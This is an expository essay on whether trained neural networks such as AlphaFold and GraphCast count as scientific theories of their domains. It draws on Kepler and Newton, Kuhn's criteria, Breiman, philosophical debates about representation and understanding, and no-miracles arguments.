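# Should learned models be judged as scientific theories of their domains?

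## What is a scientific theory, and what is a learned model?

A scientific theory is a general account of a domain, such as planetary motion or the inheritance of traits, that people use to explain what happens there and predict what will happen, even in conditions nobody has yet observed. A learned model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are set by training on data rather than by a person. In some fields, learned models now predict better than any written theory. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) write that DeepMind's network AlphaFold has essentially solved the main competition in predicting the shapes of proteins. Philosophers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether such a model is a theory, contains one, or is a different sort of thing that needs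 its own standards.

### Kepler's rules and Newton's law

The standard example in this debate is the set of rules Johannes Kepler worked out in the early seventeenth century for calculating where the planets would be. Each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, the rules brought a spectacular gain in accuracy, although they could still misplace a planet by a quarter of the Moon's width. Isaac Newton knew of seven ways of calculating orbits, only two of which used Kepler's rule about areas, and all seven were about equally accurate, so predictive success could not decide between them.

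Newton's *Principia* of 1687 put a law of force in place of the rules. Any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A single planet circling a fixed Sun under this law traces Kepler's ellipse. But the law also reaches well beyond Kepler's rules. It gives the force on a planet at any point of its path. It makes the gravity of the Sun and Moon the cause of the tides, though a proper mathematical theory of the tides had to wait for Laplace in the 1770s. It applies to comets, and the path of the comet of 1682 resembled that of 1607 closely enough to support the proposal that one comet returns every 75 years. It even accounts for the errors in Kepler's rules: the planets pull on one another, so none of them moves in an exact ellipse or traces the same orbit twice.

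Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, judge networks by comparison with Kepler and Newton. A network that predicts orbits has matched Kepler, but finding out whether it has matched Newton takes a further test. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) makes the same distinction between predicting what happens next and explaining why it happens.

The *Principia* also contains a less famous failure, Newton's attempt to write a fluid's resistance to a moving ball as a sum of separate terms, each depending on a power of the ball's speed. No such sum fitted the data from swinging pendulums. Later experiments with falling balls gave much better agreement, and Newton put the small remaining differences down to experimental error. They were actually a sign that the form of the equation was wrong, because viscosity and inertia do not contribute separately to resistance.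 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result merely a curve-fit. With gravity, the remaining differences led astronomers to forces they had not yet taken into account, whereas the resistance formula matched a good deal of data but led to no such discoveries. Anyone looking only at the agreement with the falling balls would have had trouble telling which kind of success it was.

### What a theory consists of

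Philosophers have given three main accounts of what a theory is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) applies each to Newtonian mechanics.

On the syntactic view, a theory is a set of sentences. Some are axioms and laws in a formal language, and others tie the theoretical terms to things people can measure, such as by equating "temperature" with the reading on a calibrated thermometer. This takes a lot of work. The logician Hans Hermes put considerable effort into defining just the ratio of two masses, using the speeds at which two bodies must collide and join to come to rest. He never supplied the rules connecting masses in the formalism to actual masses.

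The semantic view also describes theories mathematically, but without tying them to a particular language. On this view, a theory is a family of mathematical structures, called models, and two differently worded sets of axioms can describe the same family. One version uses a state space, where each point represents a possible condition of the system. The state space for a capsule travelling in outer space has nine dimensions, three each for position, velocity and acceleration. Newton's laws determine which paths the capsule can take through that space.

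Defenders of the pragmatic view think both of these leave out too much of what scientists do. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright points out that a law such as F = ma is abstract and doesn't describe any actual planet by itself. To get an orbit for Mars, a physicist adds the law of gravitation, treats the Sun and Mars as the only two bodies, and ignores the other planets, the asteroids and Mars's moons. The laws don't dictate those choices. On this view, the know-how behind them is part of the theory, along with analogies, purposes and even instruments.

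Some of the disagreement about whether a trained network is a theory comes from an older disagreement about what a theory is. If a theory is a set of sentences, a network is not one until somebody restates it in sentences, since a list of several million numbers contains no axioms or laws. On the semantic view, a network could qualify because it is already a mathematical structure, but somebody would still have to show that it is the right structure for the domain. On the pragmatic view, the answer depends on how scientists use the network.

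### Kuhn's criteria

Whatever theories consist of, scientists have to choose between them. Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a historian and philosopher of science, picked out five characteristics of a good theory:

- accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations;
- consistency: the theory fits with itself and with other accepted theories;
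- scope: its consequences extend far beyond the observations it was first meant to explain;
- simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused;
- fruitfulness: it discloses new phenomena, or unnoticed relationships among known ones.

Kuhn thought that scientists who share these criteria can still reasonably disagree, because each criterion is imprecise and the criteria often conflict. Copernicus's Sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the physics of the time relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and how pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only in explaining the rough pattern of the planets' movements, for which he needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Calculating a planet's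 actual position took about as much work in either system. Kuhn concluded that accuracy alone is seldom or never enough to settle the choice between theories.

This matters for learned models because they do best on accuracy, and it is much less clear how to apply the other criteria to them. Simplicity, for example, already had two meanings for Copernicus, and networks add more. A network's simplicity could be judged by its training procedure, which may fit on a page, or by the resulting parameters, which would fill a library.

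### How a network gets its parameters

Freiesleben and colleagues give a small example using records from Portuguese schools. An imaginary researcher wants to predict pupils' mathematics grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, and starts with a straight line:

predicted grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (grade in Portuguese − 12.55)

Both fitted numbers have a plain meaning. A pupil with an average grade in Portuguese, 12.55, gets a predicted 10.46 in mathematics, and each extra point in Portuguese raises the prediction by 0.77. The researcher then replaces the line with a small neural network:

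predicted grade = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

The list x holds the facts about one pupil. The first layer multiplies x by a table of numbers W₁, adds the numbers b₁, and applies a simple fixed function σ₁, typically one that turns negative values into zero. The second layer does the same to the result, and the third produces the prediction. The numbers in the W's and b's are the network's parameters.

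Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the predictions are useless. The training program measures the error in the predictions, here as the average squared difference from the true grades. It then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and moves every parameter a small step that way. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many times. The researcher keeps some of the records out of training and uses them as a test. On those records the error was 16.0 for the straight line and 8.9 for the network. However, the network had every available fact about each pupil while the line had only one, so the improvement is not due to the change of method alone.

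Large models work on the same principle. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each listing the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn the positions into tokens, like words in a text, and trained the network to predict the next token. The sequences did not include masses or forces.

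### Foundation models and world models

A foundation model is a large learned model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a new dataset and returns a function for making predictions.

A world model, in their sense, is a set of states underlying a domain, with a rule that assigns each observation to a state. In the board game Othello, an observation is a list of at most 60 moves, and the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. Different lists can lead to the same board, and a player who knows the board can work out the legal moves without knowing the earlier ones. For a planet and its sun, the state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

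Researchers differ on when a network has a world model. Vafa and colleagues look at its behaviour on new tasks, where it should give the same answer for two inputs that share a state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, look at its internal activity. They require that a simple function can recover the state from that activity, and they add conditions to exclude trivial cases, such as data from which the same function could recover the state directly. They look inside the network because it seems odd to credit a program with a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts the next board by looking up the list of moves in a table, even though its predictions are always right.

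In work on robots and game-playing agents, "world model" also means a component that predicts how the surroundings will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the term this way. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term still has no precise definition, so two papers that reach opposite conclusions about world models may have tested different things.

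### Prediction and explanation

Statisticians had a version of this argument before large networks existed. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) described nature as a black box that turns inputs into responses. An analyst may want to predict the responses or to learn how nature connects them to the inputs. Breiman divided analysts into a data-modelling culture and an algorithmic culture. Data modellers assume a form for the inside of the box, such as a straight-line relation plus noise, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it on fresh data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers, and he counted neural networks among the algorithmic tools.

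Breiman came to favor algorithmic models through consulting. In one project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, the task was to tell whether a compound contains chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into. A decision tree built from 1,500 yes-or-no questions reached 95% accuracy. Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a data model are about the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the model imitates nature well. Two models can also fit the same data equally well and give different pictures of what nature is doing, much like the seven ways of calculating an orbit. Breiman still wanted information about nature, and argued that algorithmic models can supply it more reliably. The division between the two cultures has since softened, and *Modern Data Modeling* (2021) describes two decades of deep exchange between them.

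Galit Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the distinction a sharper form. Explanatory modelling uses data to test a causal theory that the researcher already has. Predictive modelling uses data to forecast new observations, and an association will do even if nobody knows the cause. The two can pull in different directions, because the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

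expected error = noise + bias² + variance

A model's prediction error combines noise, which would remain even with a perfect model, bias, which comes from giving the model the wrong form, and variance, which comes from estimating it on a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain tries to keep the bias low, while one who wants to predict tries to keep the total error low. Suppose ten factors influence an outcome, seven of them weakly, and only thirty observations exist. A model with all ten factors has the right form, but its estimates of the weak effects will be poor. A model with only the three strong factors may well predict better, even though it is less true because it omits seven real influences.

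Prediction still matters to theory. Shmueli points out that a good predictive model shows how predictable a phenomenon is. If the best explanatory model predicts it far less accurately, theorists have something left to find. A learned model can be useful to science in this way without being a theory.

### Four things people might call the theory

When somebody claims that a network is, or contains, a theory of its domain, the claim could be about any of four things.

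The claim that a learned model is a theory is hardest to defend when it is about the model's parameters, at least if one expects them to work like the symbols in Newton's law, where m₁ stands for a mass and r for a distance. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a network's weights generally have no such counterparts in the world. A high value for one weight may raise the prediction, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the others. They also cite a unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. In their view, the model as a whole, rather than its individual parts, can represent the phenomenon.

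That suggests the input-output function, the complete mapping from inputs to predictions. Accuracy tests evaluate this function, and two networks with quite different parameters can compute the same one. But a function that gives planetary positions does not by itself give forces, any more than Kepler's rules did.

The claim could also be about how the trained model learns new tasks. Vafa and colleagues start from the fact that a small set of examples always fits many functions, so a learner has to favour some over others, and these preferences are its inductive bias. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on the masses and positions, such as force. This is closer to how physicists use Newton's law. A model can predict very well on its original task and still fail this test, as the network trained on orbits did.

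Lastly, the theory might be a statement that people extract from the network, such as a formula relating force to mass and distance. A statement like this would satisfy the syntactic view, and scientists can publish, debate and test it without the network. But it may not summarize the network accurately, and even an accurate summary may not be true of nature. Breiman's warning about confusing the model's mechanism with nature's applies here too.

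What people should demand of a model depends on whether they want a tool for prediction or a theory. A tool for prediction only needs to be accurate on cases like the ones it will be used on. An agency that uses a decision tree to screen compounds for chlorine can do so without knowing why the tree works, as long as new compounds resemble the old ones. A theory should also explain, so that people can say what would change if a planet were twice as heavy. And it should extrapolate, as Newton's law did to comets whose paths cross those of the planets at steep angles.

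A theory should also be open to refutation. Shmueli observes that anyone can check whether a predictive model predicts accurately, whereas explanatory models are harder to contradict. By that measure, a network is more open to refutation than many theories in the social sciences. But theories and networks differ in what people can learn from a failure. Newton's fourth rule of reasoning was to treat a well-supported law as exactly or very nearly true until new phenomena make it more exact or reveal exceptions. His account of the Moon was off by a factor of two for the motion of the point where its orbit is farthest from the Earth. Everyone could see that this put his law of gravitation in doubt, and the law survived because Alexis Clairaut resolved the problem about two decades after Newton's death. When a network makes a bad prediction, its developers can train it on more data until the error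 disappears. The training slightly changes millions of parameters, and it may be impossible to say which claim about the world, if any, the developers have given up.

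## Can a network represent its domain as a theory does?

If a network predicts well enough, perhaps science can do without explicit claims about the world. Chris Anderson, then the editor of the magazine *Wired*, argued in his 2008 essay *The End of Theory* that with enough data, correlations make hypotheses and models unnecessary. The philosophers Mel Andrews and Emanuele Ratti are among those who reply that theory still enters a trained model through how people choose the data and architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections) and how they use the results.

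Suppose a researcher films hundreds of pendulums and trains a network on the recordings. The inputs are the length of the string, the mass of the bob, the angle of release and the time since release. The output is the bob's angle at that time. Physicists already have a theory of this system. If one ignores friction, the angle θ changes according to

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For small swings the period is about 2π√(L/g), so a one-metre pendulum takes about two seconds to swing there and back, whatever the bob weighs. Nobody gives the network this equation. But the researcher did choose to record length, mass and angle, and to leave out the colour of the bob and the day of the week, and that choice relies on earlier mechanics.

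Researchers at Mount Sinai trained a network called Deep Patient on the medical records of more than 700,000 people to predict future illnesses. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, notes that they used existing medical knowledge to choose which conditions to predict, and left out HIV because it depends so much on behaviour.

Anderson is still partly right, because researchers can build a network with very little knowledge of its domain. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, describes weather networks that Weyn and colleagues built in 2021 with almost no meteorology. The networks' predictions were only slightly worse than those of a leading European physics-based model. Choosing temperature as an input requires some knowledge of weather, but not the equations of fluid flow. So the reply to Anderson shows that networks depend on earlier science,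 but leaves open whether the finished network contains a theory.

### The argument that networks do not represent

Philosophers of science say that a model represents its target when people can reason about the model to reach conclusions about the target, which they call surrogative inference. For example, an engineer studies a scale model of a bridge to find out where the real one will bend. In machine learning, "representation" usually means a pattern of activity inside a network. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, blames much of the confusion in this debate on people mixing up the two senses.

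Florian Boge has argued that the inside of a network has too little meaning to support surrogative inference. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, develops this doubt at length. The argument has three premises:

- people can learn about a target by reasoning about a model only if the model represents the target;
- a model represents a target only if its users interpret parts of the model as standing for parts of the target;
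- scientists who use ordinary deep networks do not interpret their parts in this way.

If all three are true, ordinary networks do not represent, and what people do with them is not surrogative inference.

In the pendulum equation, L stands for the length of the string, and a physicist can see from the formula for the period that a string four times as long will take twice as long to swing. The network's user has to enter the new length and read off the answer. Kieval calls this the bare form of surrogative inference, in which the user concludes that something is so because the model outputs it.

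The weights of a deep network generally have no individual meaning, and size alone doesn't explain this. A linear model with thousands of terms is too big for anyone to follow, but each of its coefficients still has a meaning, like the slope of the line that predicted pupils' grades. Researchers can look for meanings in a trained network with probes, small models that read a chosen quantity from its internal activity. Kieval objects that such methods mainly explain the network rather than its target, but this seems too hasty. If researchers found a quantity inside the pendulum network that behaved like energy, and changing it changed the predicted swing accordingly, they could interpret that part of the network and reason with it. Few people who use networks for prediction do this kind of work, though, so the premise about practice still holds.

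The premise that representation requires interpreted parts is more controversial. On what philosophers call substantive accounts, people can learn about a target by reasoning about a model because a real relation, such as similarity or shared structure, holds between the two. Users establish that relation by matching parts of the model to parts of the target. On deflationary accounts, no such relation is needed, and a model represents its target if a scientific community can justify the conclusions it draws from the model.

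That sounds easier for a network to satisfy, but a detailed deflationary account by Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord still asks for a lot. Users must secure five things:

- derivation: the claim about the target follows from what the model yields;
- characterization: users interpret the model's elements in light of what they know about the target;
- relevance: the model, interpreted in this way, can answer the question they are asking;
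- measurement: they have justified ways of measuring quantities and setting the model's values;
- no defeaters: no facts refute the conclusion or undercut the support for it.

Kieval thinks that users of a network can have derivation, relevance and measurement, but generally lack characterization. Mauricio Suárez has a looser account, which might count any practice of using one thing to draw conclusions about another as representation. The pendulum network would then represent pendulums, but so would a printed table of every swing the researcher had filmed. Kieval worries that this would make representation trivial.

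### Networks as idealized models

In a 2023 paper that Kieval sets out to answer, Emily Sullivan compares networks to toy models, which represent their targets despite leaving out or distorting most of them. A famous example, which Sullivan had discussed in earlier work, is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even with this low threshold, repeated moves produce a segregated board. People use the board to represent cities although no city looks like it, so a lack of resemblance shouldn't disqualify a network from representing its domain either.

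The comparison is flawed because people can say what every piece of Schelling's model stands for. The coins stand for people of different races and the empty squares for vacant houses. Kieval grants that people who build networks also idealize, but points out that they don't divide the network into parts and interpret them. The comparison shows only that a representation need not be realistic.

Duede defends a more modest version of the view. The pendulum network's inputs stand for lengths, masses, angles and times, and its output stands for an angle. Duede holds that this is enough to make the network a representation, which leaves the question of how detailed it is. Models like a simple linear regression are at the detailed end, since nearly every term corresponds to something in the target. Lattice gas models are near the other end, since they treat a fluid as if it moved on a flat grid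 in separate time steps. They reproduce large-scale flows, but anyone who took the grid for a description of a real fluid would draw false conclusions. Duede argues that there is no good reason to think networks are more detailed than lattice gas models.

One study that Duede criticizes examined a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a compound. It reported that the network's first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does and that later layers reflected interactions between elements, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the domain. Duede objects that this assumes what it should prove. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before, but it doesn't follow that each layer represents something in chemistry. And since retraining a network can change weights throughout it, there is no reason to expect any particular unit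 to have a fixed meaning.

This argument is about what to expect before examining a network, and experiments can overturn it for particular networks. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, discusses a network that researchers trained only on lists of Othello moves. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Something inside that network therefore corresponds to the board, but we can't assume the same of the pendulum network without a similar test.

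Duede and Kieval mostly agree about the facts. Both think that a network's inputs and outputs have meanings and that its internal parts, as far as anyone can usually tell, do not. They disagree about whether that is enough to say that the network represents its domain. Their agreement matters more for deciding whether to treat a network as a theory, because a theory gives people parts to reason with.

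### Building knowledge into the architecture

Kieval allows that some networks represent their targets. When designers build knowledge of the domain into a network's architecture, they give its users what Kieval calls indirect characterization. In AlphaFold2, the protein network, the designers required the estimated distances between amino acids to respect the triangle inequality, so the distance between any two can't be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Users still can't say what most of the network's internal activity stands for. But the constraint excludes many patterns that could not be true of any protein, which gives users some reason to think the network has picked up real structure.

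For the pendulum, a designer could make the network compute an energy and derive the motion from it, so that the total energy stays constant. On Kieval's view, this network could represent pendulums, while a generic network with the same accuracy would only predict them. However, the justification for this depends on how accurate the built-in theory is. Real pendulums lose energy to the air, so the constraint would help over a few swings but cause errors over several minutes.

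It is also odd that two networks with identical predictions could differ in whether they represent anything, just because people designed them differently. Kieval sometimes describes this as a difference between stronger and weaker justification, which is easier to defend. An architecture limits what a network can learn, but it doesn't show what the network learned within those limits.

### Can an opaque model help people understand?

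People might gain understanding from a network even if they can't interpret its parts. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity, people's inability to follow how a model gets from input to output. People can learn from Schelling's model of segregation without knowing which coins moved when, or even whether the model ran on a computer. But when Schelling published it, they lacked evidence that preferences about neighbours really affect where people live. Until someone supplied that evidence, they could use the model to explain how segregation could arise, but not how it actually does.

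Sullivan supports this by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how the look of a mole relates to melanoma, so the link is strong and the network can add to their understanding. The link is weaker for Deep Patient. It predicted diabetes without complications poorly, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the network's predictions depended partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The link is weakest for a network that classified people as gay or straight from dating-site photographs. Its developers offered it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but its classifications depended partly on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

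By this standard the pendulum network does very well, since many experiments connect a pendulum's length to its period. But the understanding seems to come entirely from mechanics. Someone with only the network could not say why a longer pendulum swings more slowly. Sullivan anticipates a similar objection and answers that a model keeps its explanatory role after the evidence has been gathered, as Schelling's does. This answer is more convincing for Schelling's model, which describes a mechanism, than for a network whose mechanism nobody can describe.

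Beisbart turns this worry into a set of conditions. A scientist has used a network to predict some event. For the scientist to understand why the event happened on that basis, five things must be true:

- there is an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event, includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information;
- the explanation is correct, at least in its central respects;
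- the scientist accepts it;
- the scientist can use it, for example to work out what would have happened in slightly different circumstances;
- the scientist has good reason to accept it.

A prediction by the pendulum network can be written as an argument with two premises. The first is that the string is one metre long and the bob started at ten degrees. The second is that the network's function gives the right angle for pendulums. The conclusion is that the bob is at the bottom after half a second. The second premise may well be true, but it isn't a recognizable law, cause or mechanism. Perhaps the function breaks down into steps that include the pull of gravity. Training and running the network doesn't show whether it does, so the researcher has no explanation to accept or use. A physics-based weather simulation can be just as hard to follow, but scientists know it contains an explanation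 because its programmers put the equations of fluid flow into it.

Scientists sometimes know this about a network. Lemos and colleagues trained one on the orbits of the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it, but they had built his second and third laws of motion into its design. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The phrase also fits the energy-conserving pendulum network. Beisbart's point shows that Sullivan's account is incomplete, because strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations is not evidence that it contains an explanation.

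Beisbart accepts that people can learn about causes by running a network many times. The researcher could make the bob heavier, see no change in the predicted swing, then lengthen the string and see the swing slow down. Knüsel and Baumberger did something similar with a climate model learned from data, which reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences such as greenhouse gases. But the method can mislead. If all the heavy bobs in the recordings hung from long strings, the network might attribute some of the effect of length to mass. To rule this out, the researcher already has to know a good deal about what affects a pendulum's swing.

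A version of the no-miracles argument wouldn't need such knowledge. If a network succeeded across an extremely broad range of cases, it would be surprising if it had not learned the relevant laws or causes. Beisbart has no objection to this argument in principle, but thinks present networks succeed across too narrow a range for it to work.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn asks whether the network itself understands, and defines understanding so that it requires neither consciousness nor language. A system understands some property of its target to the extent that it contains an adequate internal model, the model tracks the property without merely memorizing cases, stable rules connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive predictions. For the pendulum, the connecting rules convert seconds and degrees into input numbers and the output back into an angle.

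Memorization has a mathematical definition here. A hypothesis H captures a pattern in the data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the length of the shortest description of the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the length of what remains to be said about the data once the hypothesis is known, and L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data. A table of swings gets longer with every new recording. The pendulum equation stays one line long and leaves only measurement errors to list. Freeborn adds a practical test, which is that predictions should stay the same when irrelevant details change.

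A pendulum network could easily pass to some degree, and Freeborn thinks many networks do. But according to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, they typically have a patchwork that works locally. Its internal quantities don't match the domain's natural variables, and it doesn't derive many cases from a few principles the way a good theory does.

A common type of network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. If it is trained to predict a pendulum's angle from the time, it approximates the wave of the swing with short straight segments, which can be very accurate over the times it was trained on. Past the last boundary between regions, the prediction follows a single straight line, so the predicted angle either stays constant or grows without limit.

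Freeborn compared two systems trained on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It captured the rhythm of the apparent motion, including the loops where Mars seems to go backwards, but it did not represent an orbit. The other had Kepler's ellipse and area rule built in and had to learn only a few numbers. It estimated the eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, at 0.096, against a modern value of 0.093. Most of this result seems to come from the built-in laws, and Freeborn concedes that how much learning contributed is debatable.

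Some networks find a single rule with less help. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026), Freeborn argues that patchworks are the default for three reasons: a large network can fit the same data in many ways, training by small steps tends to reach local solutions early, and nothing in the basic procedure favors a simpler solution once the predictions are right. The main counterexample is a network that learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, such as 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. At first it gets the training examples right but fails on pairs the researchers held back. Much later in training, it suddenly gets nearly all of those right too. Analysis of its internal computations shows that it now uses a single procedure for every pair.

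Freeborn attributes the change to a training penalty on large parameter values, which favours simpler solutions, and to the domain having a simple rule for the network to find. This is good evidence that unification is possible, but much weaker evidence of how common it is, since few scientific domains are as simple as remainders. In Freeborn's other arithmetic example, a 2025 study of language models, Nikankin and colleagues found a collection of separate heuristics instead of one rule.

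Pendulums do have a simple rule, so a suitable penalty might lead a network to a unified solution, but that solution could still be wrong. If the researcher filmed only swings of up to 20 degrees, a rule that gives every release angle the same period would be off by less than 1%. For a pendulum released at 90 degrees, the true period is 18% longer than that rule predicts.

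## Does accurate prediction show that a model has found the law?

Predictive success must be some evidence that a model has found the law, even though a pendulum network can predict well with the wrong rule. The best-known attempt to explain why is the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam put forward in 1975. He used it to support scientific realism, the view that well-confirmed theories are typically at least approximately true. Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

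Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, states the no-miracles argument in terms of probabilities. According to this argument, we would expect a theory to succeed if it is at least approximately true, but its success would be a very unlikely accident if it is not. A successful theory is therefore probably approximately true.

### The base-rate objection

The philosopher Colin Howson objected in 2000 that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test gives the right answer for 95% of people who have it and 95% of people who don't. Among 100,000 people, the test correctly flags 95 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 who are well. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the chance that they are ill is 95 in 5,090, or less than 2%. Dyck reports that people in psychological studies most often put the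 chance of illness after a positive result on such a test at 95%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result for theories. Let T mean that a theory is approximately true and S that it is successful. Then

P(T | S) = P(S | T) P(T) / [P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | not T) P(not T)]

Suppose a true theory succeeds with probability 0.95, a false one with probability 0.05, and the prior probability P(T) is 0.001. The probability that a successful theory is true is again below 2%. The two premises of the no-miracles argument put no limit on how low the prior can be. The realist can't simply assume a higher prior, because realists and their opponents disagree about how high it should be.

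Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a repair in 2018. People can't observe how many theories are true, but they can observe how many succeed, and this restricts the prior. Every success comes from either a true theory or a false one, so

P(S) = P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | not T) [1 − P(T)]

and solving for the prior gives

P(T) = [P(S) − P(S | not T)] / [P(S | T) − P(S | not T)]

In 2024 the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel worked through an example in which accurate theories succeed with probability 0.9, inaccurate ones succeed with probability 0.1, and 30% of all theories in the field succeed. The prior probability that a theory is accurate is then (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Out of 1,000 theories, 250 would be accurate and 225 of those would succeed, along with 75 of the 750 inaccurate ones. A theory that succeeds would therefore have a 225/300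 = 0.75 probability of being accurate. So the argument from success to accuracy can work even in a field where most theories fail.

The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers, though. If only 15% of theories succeed, the prior falls to about 0.06 and the final probability to 0.375. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, notes that estimating the success rate also requires deciding what counts as a theory, a success and a field. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender have argued that nobody can fairly sample all the theories scientists ever considered.

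Dyck points out that the relevant success rate covers every theory scientists chose to test, not just the famous ones, which are famous because they succeeded. Scientists also discard hopeless ideas before testing them, so the false theories that reach a test will succeed more often than false theories in general. If this filtering raised the tested false theories' chance of success from 0.1 to 0.25, the 0.75 in the example would drop to about 0.23. Nyström defends the repair and treats such difficulties as practical. People who accept the premises but start with different priors should come to agree as more test results come in.

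### The argument applied to networks

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel argue that anyone who accepts this argument for theories should accept a version of it for AI systems. Their version replaces approximate truth with accurate representation in the conclusion, because people can state a theory in sentences, which can be true, but a network such as AlphaFold 2 stores numbers. Accurate representation comes in degrees and doesn't require sentences. A map can be accurate, for example, although a map as such is neither true nor false. They add that realists who hold the semantic view of theories need a notion like this anyway.

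Kieval and Duede would question how much a network represents. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that representation doesn't require a user who intends it. On the leading naturalistic theories of mind, a brain state can be about something because of what causes it or what function it has, and a network's states could have content in the same way. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that networks have no intentions. But it doesn't give scientists parts of the network that they can interpret and reason with, which Kieval found missing.

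A network also has no part that anyone can point to as its theory. The three philosophers reply that theories have never made predictions alone. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier predicted the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, using Newton's laws, estimates of masses, a simplified solar system and several mathematical approximations. He also used the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun that is far from true in general. His success supports the accuracy of this combination as a whole rather than of each part, and the philosophers want to draw the same kind of conclusion about a network.

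Their main example is AlphaFold 2. At a competition in 2020, it predicted the backbones of proteins with a median error of 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. This success would be hard to explain if the network systematically misrepresented proteins, for instance by breaking the rules of geometry. Training explains how the network came to have its parameters, but the argument is about why those parameters work. A network with the same parameters would predict just as well even if it had never been trained.

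The conclusion is only that a successful system probably represents the target of its task accurately, which for AlphaFold 2 means the shapes of proteins. It could do that without containing a law of how proteins fold, so it may be closer to Kepler's work than to Newton's. Rowbottom and colleagues also don't estimate the probabilities for AI systems, most importantly the chance that an inaccurate network succeeds. That chance could easily be higher than for theories that people write down, because training adjusts millions of parameters until the predictions fit, and the usual test uses cases of the same kind that were held back from training.

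Their later paper, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), claims more cautiously that predictive success supports the existence of hidden quasi-representations, which would count as representations if they were about something. In GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather network, a pattern of activity might function as a representation of a storm would, whether or not it is about storms. Because this claim assumes less, it is more plausible, and even an anti-realist can accept it.

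The idea of quasi-representations might be trivial if every successful predictor has them, but the paper defends it against this objection. Researchers can also look for particular quasi-representations. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) adapted tools for studying language models and found interpretable physical features in GraphCast's internal activity. Such a finding is better evidence about what is inside a network than the accuracy of its forecasts.

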